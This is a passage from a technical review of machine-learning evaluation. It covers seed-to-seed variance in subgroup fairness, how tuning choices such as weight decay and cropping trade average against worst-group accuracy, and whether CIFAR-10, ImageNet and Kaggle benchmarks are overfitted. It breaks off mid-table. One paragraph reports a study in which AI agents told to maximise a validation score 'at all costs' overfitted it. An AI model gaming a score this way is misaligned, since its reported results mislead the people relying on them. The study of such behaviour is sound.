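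Studies of language and speech found clearer differences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard data. The study then tested them on sentence types designed to expose shortcuts. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on one type, which included judging whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor. Noise could produce such a range only if the test had about a dozen sentences of this type, and it had far more. However, accuracy was fairly stable in five of the test's six main categories, so unusual sentences don't always produce unstable accuracy. The unstable category contained pairs of sentences that share all their words but differ in meaning, and presumably few training examples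 penalise a model for ignoring word order.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) studied demographic groups directly, by fine-tuning a speech recognition model on 460 hours of audiobooks with six random seeds. Across seeds, the word error rate differed by only up to 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings. On a third dataset, the error rate for Black speakers, the group the model served worst, differed by up to 4.68 points, while the 95% interval for sampling error was 1.76 points wide. A range over six runs usually covers about 2.5 standard deviations and a 95% interval about 3.9, so the standard deviation across seeds was roughly four times that of the sampling error.

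The researchers also checked for noise by enlarging a test set of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. They measured disparity as the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's. The larger set made the sampling interval for this ratio nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22. Measurement noise would have shrunk much more, so the differences between seeds were real. But they were mostly differences in overall quality. The disparity between accents had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate, and only 4% of its variance remained after the researchers adjusted for that rate. For the gap between ethnic groups, 81% remained, so the seed did change how unequally the model performed across those groups.

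The speech model was trained on audiobooks and tested on speakers recorded in other settings, so the test involved a distribution shift as well as subgroups. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the effect of the seed on most measures. The evidence suggests that real differences between runs are likely for groups that are missing from the training data or very unlike the rest of it. Such differences are plausible but much less well established for groups that are merely uncommon.

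### Data order and under-represented groups

*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of ordinary subgroups. For their main task, they trained 50 networks to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000, using census data on 195,665 people. They measured the gap in average odds between women and men, which is the mean of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. The gap varied far more between runs than the F1 score did.

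Two earlier studies found similar patterns. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a language model trained to detect toxic comments had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 to 0.80 across seeds, but its gap in equalized odds, a closely related measure, ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) found that subgroup performance on hospital records varied substantially between seeds with similar overall performance. They also found that small samples limited how accurately they could estimate disparities.

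Ganesh and colleagues looked for the cause. They varied the initial weights and the order of the training data separately, and tracked the gap after every epoch from 100 to 300. When runs shared a data order but started from different weights, their gaps rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 for runs that shared initial weights but not data order. The order of the most recent examples mattered most, and a single epoch in a chosen order changed the gap substantially.

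One of their experiments also tests for noise, though they didn't design it to. They took the data orders that had given the smallest and largest gaps on validation data and used them to train 1,000 other saved models a little further. The gaps on the test set, which contained different people, moved in the expected direction. That shouldn't have happened if the original differences were due to chance in who was in the validation data. The test set was also large, with about 39,000 people, so the variation in fairness looks largely real for this task.

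Predictions were most volatile for women earning over $50,000, the least represented group. The share of these women whose predictions changed during the later epochs was almost twice as large as in any other group. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the group's size, and the pattern recurred in their other two datasets. But a small group can also be harder to classify, with more of its members close to the boundary between the two predictions, and the researchers didn't vary a group's size while keeping its difficulty fixed.

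All runs also used the same split into training, validation and test data, and a different split could have produced different gaps. The networks were tiny, with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons in most experiments, so the finding about data order may not extend to larger ones. In Jordan's 64-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, changing only the initial weights produced as much variation in accuracy as changing all sources of randomness at once. Multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 changed almost as many predictions as using a different seed.

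### Tests that would separate real differences from noise

A real difference should recur on new data, and one recent ranking of vulnerable subgroups did badly by this standard. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, a random forest and a logistic regression, across 158 subgroups. It gave each subgroup a vulnerability score that combined its death rate with the gap in AUC between the two models. The ranking by this score on test data had a correlation of 0.032 with the ranking by AUC gap on validation data, though each set had over 50,000 patients.

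That number is not as bad as it looks. Only one of the two rankings included the death rate, so they wouldn't have matched perfectly even without noise. The study also compared two types of model rather than two seeds of the same model, and the random forest was clearly better overall, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.75. The study's simulations show the risk with small groups more directly. In a subgroup of 25 patients with no true difference between the models, the method detected a difference 61% of the time.

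Jordan's two methods would work better, because they apply to a subgroup as well as a whole test set. Both require each run's prediction for every member of the group. A researcher could divide the group at random and check whether the runs that do well on one half also do well on the other, or use the estimator to subtract the noise. The estimator also works for a TPR, using only the real cases in a group, because its proof doesn't depend on the type of error. For a TPR disparity, the researcher would subtract the noise from both groups.

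These methods can't compensate for a very small sample. With 50 runs, a variance estimate is typically off by about 20%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, as in the 50-case example, real differences with a standard deviation below about 3 points would be hard to detect. More runs would help. More test cases would also help because they reduce the noise without changing the real differences, which is why the enlarged accent test was so informative.

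Comparing two configurations is harder than comparing two runs, because each configuration needs several seeds. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, propose adding the variance between seeds to the ordinary sampling variance:

$$SE^2_{\text{total}} = SE^2_{\text{sampling}} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$$

$\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between seeds for methods A and B. The researchers set both to 1 point and calculate that a 1-point advantage in medical imaging is unreliable however large the test set is. But they took this value from studies with only 16 to 188 test cases, where much of the variation between seeds may itself be noise, so the formula could count some noise twice. They acknowledge that they may overestimate the problem for large test sets. Using the distribution-wise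 variance for $\delta_A^2$ and $\delta_B^2$ would avoid the double counting.

If Forde and colleagues kept their 50 chest X-ray models' predictions for each patient, they could settle the question without training any new models. They could apply both of Jordan's methods to men and women separately to find out how much of the disparity really depended on the seed.

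## Which tuning choices raise the average and harm some groups?

Changing the random seed changes a model unpredictably, so a group that does badly in one run may do well in the next. Changing a hyperparameter, however, can shift results in a consistent direction. If the configuration with the best average is bad for a particular group, everyone who selects by average accuracy will choose a model that fails that group. The clearest evidence concerns weight decay, training length and image cropping, though which direction is harmful usually depends on the data and the training method.

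### How a model memorises the exceptions

Researchers made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting pictures of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land, so the background predicts the label in the training data even though it has nothing to do with what the label means. This is called a spurious correlation. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy on each group for a network trained on this dataset in the standard way. The numbers of training images come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021).

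| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |

A model that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly, and networks tend to learn easy features like this first. A large network can then reach 100% training accuracy by memorising incidental details of each of the 240 remaining images. Those details don't help it classify a new picture of a duck in a forest, so it relies on the background and classifies the duck as a landbird.

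There is evidence for both stages. When Liu and colleagues stopped training early, the network misclassified 49 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues found that some models eventually correctly classified every training example in their worst group but still did much worse on that group in the test set.

Idrissi and colleagues also built an artificial example in which one feature was enough to classify almost perfectly. They added a misleading feature that was easier to learn and 1,200 features of pure noise. With ordinary training, a simple linear classifier instead used the misleading feature for the majority and memorised the minority from the noise. On Waterbirds, selecting by average accuracy does little to prevent this kind of failure if waterbirds on land are as rare in the validation data as in the training data.

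Regularisation means anything that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as weight decay or stopping training early. It makes memorising harder, but it doesn't by itself stop a model from relying on the background, and the model may get the exceptions wrong in training too. Regularisation helps more when the training method also gives extra weight to rare examples. The extra weight makes little difference if a network can fit every example perfectly, because there are no errors left to weight, but when regularisation prevents a perfect fit, it influences which examples the network gets right. Idrissi and colleagues note that mathematicians have proved a version of this only for linear models, but the results of their experiments with deep networks were consistent with it.

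### Tuning the same methods for different scores

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the tuning target directly. They took three training methods designed to help rare groups, tuned each one for average accuracy on the validation set, and then tuned it again for worst-group accuracy. None of the methods uses group labels during training:

- CVaR DRO minimises the loss on whichever fraction of the examples currently has the highest loss.
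- Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that the biased model finds hard.
- Just Train Twice (JTT), the team's own method, trains a model briefly, then trains a second one on data that repeats the first model's mistakes many times.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test set. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the worst group is blond men.

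| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Tuning the three methods for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered their worst-group accuracy by 13.9 to 52.8 points. The choice of tuning score mattered more than the choice of method. When tuned for the worst group, the best and worst methods were only 10.8 points apart on Waterbirds and 16.7 points apart on CelebA. When tuned for the average, all three had lower worst-group accuracy than standard training tuned for the worst group, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

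Liu and colleagues report that tuning for the average typically led to weaker regularisation and more training epochs. But that may not explain the whole drop, because these methods also have hyperparameters of their own. JTT, for example, has a setting for how many times to repeat each misclassified training example, and setting it to one turns JTT back into standard training. Tuning for the average might therefore partly disable what makes these methods work.

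Idrissi and colleagues tested standard training on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% across the four datasets when they selected models by worst-group accuracy, and 15.6 points less when they selected by average accuracy. So selecting by average accuracy can lower worst-group accuracy under standard training as well as specialised methods.

Improving accuracy on the worst-performing group can lower average accuracy. Just Train Twice (JTT) had worst-group accuracy 16.2 points higher than standard training, averaged over four datasets, but its average accuracy was 4.2 points lower than the best method's. A developer who saw only the averages would reject JTT.

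Tuning for the worst group requires group labels on the validation data, though not necessarily many. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, about 120 images, it still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy. With half as many images, accuracy fell to 76.0%.

Newer studies of this problem often tune for the worst group. *SpurCon* (2026), which covers medical imaging, chooses configurations by worst-group accuracy and uses average accuracy only to check stability. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that every method it compares, including those meant to work without group information, uses that information to select the final model. A developer with no group labels should therefore expect worse results than these studies report.

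### Learning rate, weight decay and training length

Idrissi and colleagues ran the most detailed of these hyperparameter searches. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random configurations, trained each one five times, and chose the configuration and the epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Besides standard training, they tried two simple ways to balance the groups. Group reweighting samples the training images so that every group appears equally often. Group subsampling discards images until every group is as small as the smallest one. These were the best configurations for images:

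| Dataset | Method | Learning rate | Weight decay | Epochs | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 257 | 85.5% |
| Waterbirds | Group reweighting | 0.00001 | 1 | 3 | 87.6% |
| Waterbirds | Group subsampling | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 175 | 89.1% |
| CelebA | Standard | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 40 | 79.7% |
| CelebA | Group reweighting | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 6 | 84.3% |
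| CelebA | Group subsampling | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 8 | 85.6% |

Reweighting worked best with a low learning rate, strong weight decay and very short training. This makes sense on Waterbirds, where reweighting shows the network each picture of a waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each picture of a landbird on land. There are only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, so a long run would give the network many chances to memorise them. On all four datasets, the best reweighted model used the lowest learning rate in the search, and an even lower one might have done better.

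Subsampling was much less sensitive to weight decay and early stopping. Restricting the comparison to models with the weakest weight decay and no early stopping lowered mean worst-group accuracy by 12 points for reweighting and 9.4 for standard training, but only 1.5 for subsampling.

Tuning for the average may often lead to too little regularisation, but more regularisation isn't always better for the worst group. With standard training, the best run on Waterbirds was long. The five best configurations on CelebA all used fairly strong weight decay, while the five best on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, all used the weakest weight decay available.

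The hyperparameter search itself also seems to matter a great deal. Standard training reached 79.7% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA in these experiments, compared with 47.2% in those of Liu and colleagues, although both teams tuned for that group. The experiments may have differed in other ways, but the gap is as large as many of the gains that researchers report for new methods.

Later work complicates the advice about training length. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained newer networks for longer than usual and balanced the classes rather than the groups, for example by showing the network blond and non-blond people equally often. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. They believe the networks overfitted to the rare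 group within the rare class, such as blond men, because they saw the same few examples so often. Stopping at the right time seemed to prevent the collapse, but a developer needs some measure of worst-group accuracy to know when to stop.

LaBonte and colleagues also found that larger pretrained networks generally did better on the worst group, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes. A developer who tested model size without balancing could wrongly conclude that larger networks don't help the worst group.

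A more recent experiment in *Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) shows the same kind of interaction between hyperparameters. It compared three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay for several methods, using small classifiers trained on features from a fixed image model. For invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in different settings, stronger weight decay raised worst-group accuracy from 51.12% to 60.50% and barely changed the mean accuracy across groups. For Group DRO, which trains directly on the loss of the worst group, stronger weight decay could help or harm depending on the learning rate. It would therefore be risky to tune the learning rate first and assume that the best weight decay stays the same.

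### Cropping images

Data augmentation can harm particular classes even without a misleading background. The standard recipe for ImageNet crops each training image at random, keeping between 8% and 100% of its area, and enlarges the crop to full size. This teaches a network to recognise objects from their parts. Lowering the 8% minimum makes the augmentation stronger.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained 20 ResNet-50 networks at each of several minimum crop sizes. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on some classes, such as "barn spider" (from 68% to 46%) and "academic gown" (from 62% to 40%).

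These are extreme cases from 1,000 classes, and with 50 validation images per class, a 22-point drop is only 11 images. Averaging over 20 networks reduces the noise from the random seed but not from the choice of photographs. The researchers' significance test better shows how common the harm is. For 2.6% of classes, the test rejected the hypothesis that cropping helped, at 99% confidence. That is 26 classes, compared with at most about 10 expected by chance alone. The figure was 0.7% for a vision transformer and 0.0% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, so the problem depends heavily on the architecture.

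An earlier comparison also found that few classes consistently do worse. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, trained five networks with random crops and five with a fixed central crop, then compared each network in the first group with each in the second. On average, 12.3% of classes did worse with random crops in each comparison, but only 17 classes did worse in more than 70% of comparisons. Much of the apparent harm in any single comparison was therefore probably run-to-run variation. But a few effects were very consistent. "Cassette player", for example, did worse in all 25 comparisons, by an average of 22 points.

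Crops harm some classes more than others partly because some objects can be recognised from a smaller part than others. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (Angelakis and Rass, 2024) found these class differences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when crops removed 36% of the image's height and width. Accuracy on coats began falling from 86% when crops removed 10%, and was near zero at 43%, so no single crop strength is best for both classes. The researchers ran only four networks per setting, but these differences are far too large for the random seed to explain. A Swin transformer, which processes images in patches, was less affected than the convolutional networks.

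The harm can also carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet with different crop strengths, froze their weights, and trained a new final layer on iNaturalist, which covers 10,000 types of plants, animals and other organisms. Accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30% as the cropping during ImageNet training got stronger. One class out of 10,000 is weak evidence about the typical effect, but it shows that a setting chosen for its average accuracy on a benchmark can harm a group that isn't in the benchmark, even if a developer who reuses the network never crops an image.

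### How much of the harm is real?

Some of the apparent damage comes from ImageNet's labels. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the ResNet-50 experiment and scored it with a second set of labels, which gives each image every label that human reviewers judged to fit it. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for example. Stronger cropping makes a network favour "sunglasses", which lowers measured accuracy on "sunglass" even though the two classes are indistinguishable.

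Strong cropping lowered accuracy by more than 4 points on 83 classes with the original labels, but on only 37 with the corrected labels, and none of those lost more than 11 points. Accuracy on the 50 classes that had lost the most fell by 1 point instead of 5. "Barn spider", the most prominent example from the earlier study, had its highest accuracy with the strongest cropping.

Kirichenko and colleagues then examined which classes the networks confused. Of the confusions in the most affected classes, about 53% were between similar objects such as a frying pan and a wok, 21% were between objects that often appear together, 16% were between classes with nearly the same meaning, and 10% were between unrelated objects such as a bath towel and a pillow. Most of the confusions were therefore between classes that differ in meaning. Class imbalance also seemed to contribute. ImageNet has 104 classes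 with fewer training images than the rest, and 21% of them were among the most affected, which is roughly twice the share expected by chance, or more.

According to the researchers, cropping harms some classes by making different classes look alike. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network learns to label wheels as cars, so cropping car images lowers accuracy on the "wheel" class.

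This would explain why Balestriero and colleagues couldn't protect the classes that random cropping harmed by turning it off for them. Those classes kept getting worse as cropping of the other classes became stronger. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted cropping for the classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car". For each of these classes, they chose the cropping strength that gave the fewest missed examples and false positives combined. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 with the original labels.

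| Cropping policy | All 1,000 classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| Off for the harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

A developer choosing between strong and mild cropping by average accuracy would pick strong cropping, which gains 2.5 points on 950 classes and loses 5.2 on the other 50. Adjusting the cropping for 50 classes recovered almost half of that loss and lowered the average by only 0.11 points. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, adjusting it for 10 classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.28% to 55.49%. The gains may be slightly overstated, since the researchers appear to have chosen the adjustments using the same validation images they used to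 measure the results.

Balestriero and colleagues found that increasing weight decay helped some ImageNet classes and harmed others. They saw the same pattern with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In some of the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments, however, stronger weight decay protected the rare groups, so advice from one kind of problem can do harm when applied to another.

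Pruning, which removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller, may have similar effects. Balestriero and colleagues cite work by Hooker and colleagues in which pruning increased bias against under-represented features. But another study by Hooker's team, cited by Kirichenko and colleagues, found that the images most affected by pruning are often mislabelled, contain several objects or require fine distinctions. Some of the damage from pruning may therefore also reflect bad labels.

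### When the average is a good guide

The strongest evidence that average and worst-group accuracy don't generally conflict comes from tabular data, such as census records. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 types of model on eight datasets. They divided each dataset into four groups by two attributes, usually race and sex. Across configurations, average and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87, so models with higher average accuracy usually did better on their worst group too.

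Models that combine many decision trees, such as XGBoost, matched or beat nearly all the methods designed for fairness or robustness on worst-group accuracy, although they were trained to optimise only average performance. They were also less sensitive to hyperparameters, and tuning them took much less computing time. A sweep of about 12,000 XGBoost configurations on the largest dataset took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 runs of a robust neural network method took 58 days of GPU time.

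A correlation of 0.87 is less reassuring when the choice is between good models. Gardner and colleagues calculated it over whole sweeps, which include some configurations that do badly on every group. If the accuracies of the leading candidates varied only a tenth as much as those in the full sweep, and the scatter around the trend stayed the same, the correlation among these candidates would be only about 0.17. Average accuracy can therefore rule out bad models but give little indication of which of the best ones performs better on its worst group.

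The tasks also differ from Waterbirds, where researchers deliberately added a shortcut that works for 95% of the training data and fails for the rest. Race and sex in census data may not create such a strong conflict. Gardner and colleagues didn't identify why trees did so well, but thought it was probably due to their high overall accuracy on tabular data. A well-tuned tree model is a sensible default for such data, and selecting it by average accuracy seems much less dangerous than on CelebA.

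If some hyperparameter settings were always unfair, developers could avoid them. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, looked for such settings in logistic regression. They modelled the causal relationships among the variables in six datasets, including census and criminal justice records. They then generated pairs of slightly different datasets by changing those relationships, for example by reversing the direction of one. For each dataset in a pair, they ranked the hyperparameters by their influence on the gap in true positive rate between groups.

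The hyperparameter rankings changed a lot between each dataset and its altered counterpart. Whether the model included an intercept (a constant term) was among the four most influential hyperparameters for five of the six original datasets, but for only one of the six altered ones. Monjezi and colleagues found no evidence that any hyperparameter choice is universally fair or unfair.

Their method probably exaggerates the instability, because it searches for pairs of datasets for which different hyperparameters matter. The two lists of four hyperparameters shared fewer than one entry on average, whereas lists drawn at random from the nine that appear would share nearly two. The result shows that a small change in the data can alter which settings matter, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and it covers only logistic regression. Monjezi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tizpaz-Niari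 and colleagues, which found that some settings of decision trees and random forests, such as the number of features used at each split, could consistently introduce unfairness.

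## Has heavy tuning overfitted the standard benchmarks?

"Overtuned to a benchmark" can mean two things. The first is adaptive overfitting, in which researchers have chosen so many models by their scores on one test set that the scores no longer predict accuracy on new images of the same kind. The second is specialisation, in which the scores may still predict that accuracy, but the method suits that dataset and does less well on others, such as chest X-rays. Researchers can detect adaptive overfitting by testing on new images from the same source, but they need a different dataset to detect specialisation. Several teams have looked for adaptive overfitting on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and elsewhere, and found surprisingly little.

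### Why researchers expected a problem

The highest of many test scores is partly luck. Suppose a researcher built 1,000 models without looking at the test set, each with a true accuracy of 94%, then kept the one that scored highest on the 10,000 test images. Its score would be about 0.8 percentage points above its true accuracy if the models' errors were unrelated, and closer if they made similar mistakes.

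*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) explains that the risk of overfitting a benchmark grows when researchers see each score before designing the next model. In an extreme example, a researcher submits 1,000 sets of random guesses for a test set of 10,000 images in two classes, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and then labels each image by majority vote. The vote would be right on about 60% of the test images but only 50% of new ones.

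Nobody develops image classifiers like that, but researchers do reuse test data heavily. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, evaluates the model on the validation set after every epoch and keeps the best checkpoint. That validation set is usually also the test set.

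### A new test set for CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, tested for adaptive overfitting by collecting about 2,000 new images. They drew these from the same source as CIFAR-10, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under roughly 75,000 keywords. They found the keyword for every CIFAR-10 image and kept the 25 most common keywords for each class. One researcher picked new pictures by following the original labelling instructions, and another reviewed them. The team removed near-duplicates and matched the original proportions of each keyword. To avoid biasing the selection, they didn't run any classifier on the images until the set was complete.

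All 30 models they tested did worse on the new images. These are five of them:

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 points |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 points |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
| VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 points |
| AlexNet | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 points |

The pattern across models suggests that adaptive overfitting did not cause these drops, despite their size. Later models could benefit more from years of tuning on the original test set. If their progress had come from fitting those particular images, they should have lost the most on new ones. Instead, the most accurate models lost the fewest points, and each extra point on the original test set went with about 1.6 extra points on the new one. The ranking also changed little, with the top model staying first and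 no model moving by more than four places.

This argument shows that progress on CIFAR-10 was not mostly an illusion, but a little adaptive overfitting is still possible. Measured by the growth in errors rather than by points of accuracy lost, the best model did worse than AlexNet, the weakest network. Its error rate grew by a factor of 2.4, from 2.9% to 7.0%, while AlexNet's grew by a factor of 1.7.

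Another of the team's experiments gives cleaner evidence because it involves no newly collected images. They added the original test images to the training data and held out 10,000 of the original training images for testing, repeating this with five different held-out sets. If years of selection had inflated scores on the original test images, scores on these other images should have been lower. But VGG-15 scored between 93.5% and 94.0%, compared with 93.0% on the original test set, and the other two networks did about as well as before.

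Recht and colleagues also checked whether the hyperparameters were too closely fitted to the original test set. They tried 175 combinations of learning rate, dropout and weight decay for a VGG network, and the best raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.25% to 85.84%. That is about 12 more images classified correctly, and some of the gain is presumably luck, since they picked the best combination using the same images. Retuning recovered very little of the 8-point drop.

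The likeliest explanation for the drop is that the new images were slightly harder. In a follow-up that also covered ImageNet, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the change in error into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

A model has error rates $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ on the populations of images from which those sets were drawn. The difference $L_S - L_D$ measures adaptive overfitting, $L_D - L_{D'}$ measures the change in difficulty, and $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is sampling error, which was only about one percentage point. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old test set again did better on the new one. Accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels when the new test set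 contained only the easiest candidate images.

Even a careful attempt to match difficulty can fail. The ImageNet team measured an image's quality by the share of human reviewers who accepted its label. With few reviewers per image, this measure is noisy, so some images score high by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, repeated the measurement and corrected for the resulting bias. This left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained, and adaptive overfitting is only one possible cause of those 3.6 points.

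### Kaggle competitions and deliberate test-set tuning

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, avoids the problem of matching difficulty. It usually divides each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but only the private scores, revealed at the end, decide the winner. Public scores consistently higher than the private ones are therefore a sign of adaptive overfitting.

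Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, analysed 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 scored by accuracy, public and private scores differed by no more than 2 points on average, and either was about equally likely to be higher. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the public and private parts of the test set weren't comparable. The other four had very small test sets, or effectively small ones, such as about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

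The best submissions showed slightly more overfitting. In one competition with over 24,000 submissions, public scores among the top tenth were about a point too high. Based on the competitions scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues suggest that a reasonable minimum size for a test set is 10,000 examples. CIFAR-10 just meets this minimum, but each of its classes has only 1,000 test images.

In the most direct experiment, Fregonara and colleagues deliberately tuned on the test set, which researchers are supposed to avoid. For each of eight networks on CIFAR-10, they trained 30 random configurations and compared the one that did best on validation data with the one that did best on the test set. They did this 30 times per network, with a new split of the data each time. Choosing on the test set raised the average test score by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the network, and didn't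 change the networks' ranking. In almost half the repeats, both methods chose the same configuration.

The effect was larger on MRPC, a dataset of about 4,000 sentence pairs, where test-set tuning inflated scores by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Each search was short and random, so the experiment can't measure what happens when thousands of researchers react to one another's results for years. The studies of new test sets and Kaggle are better evidence about that.

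### Why reuse does so little damage

One explanation is that researchers learn very little about individual test images from a score. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this with AI agents that developed models for eight tasks, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The agents made as many as several hundred attempts at a task, using validation scores to decide what to try next. Their validation scores stayed close to their scores on unseen data.

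In another version, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far, and they did just as well. This restriction limits how much they can overfit. For an agent that reaches its seventh improvement within 50 attempts, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers. With everything else fixed, the validation data can therefore lead to at most $N$ = 14 million different models. With $n$ validation examples, the difference between validation and true accuracy is at most

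$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 5,000 examples and a $\delta$ of about 0.007, that comes to 4.7 points. The differences that Bertran and colleagues observed between validation and unseen data were smaller still, at 1.9 points or less.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. This led to overfitting, with the validation result more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Ordinary hyperparameter tuning gives a developer much less room to overfit, because a handful of settings can't store the answers to thousands of images.

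### A valid average can still hide a group

These studies compare only averages, so they don't show that models perform evenly across subgroups. A model whose errors all fall in one CIFAR-10 class could have the same average on a fresh test set with the same class proportions, and would then pass a test for adaptive overfitting.

The new CIFAR-10 test set was especially unlikely to reveal failures on rare groups. When choosing images, Recht and colleagues left out uncommon keywords, which account for up to 5% of CIFAR-10, to avoid making the test harder by accident. They kept the other keywords in their original proportions, so a small group in the old test set had just as little influence on the new average.

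Subgroups may help explain the drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the two test sets contain different proportions of easy and hard images. Suppose a network gets 98% of easy images right and 50% of hard ones. If 10% of the images are hard, it scores 93.2%. If 27% are hard, it scores 85.0%, although its accuracy on each kind hasn't changed. This is only an illustration, and the researchers did not search for groups that CIFAR-10 models fail to learn, leaving that to future work.

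Publishing a score for every group would expose poor performance on any of them, but it would also reveal more about the test set. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that in the worst case the test set must be much larger when a benchmark reports many criteria instead of one.

### Overtuning within a single search

A developer can also make a bad choice in a single search, even with validation data that nobody has used before. Schneider and colleagues define overtuning by looking at each configuration that held the best validation score at some point in the search. Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the leader after $t$ configurations. Overtuning is the leader's true error minus the lowest true error of any leader so far:

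$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

Here is an invented search of four configurations, with a test set large enough to give the true error:

| Configuration | Validation error | Test error | Leader | Leader's test error minus validation error | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
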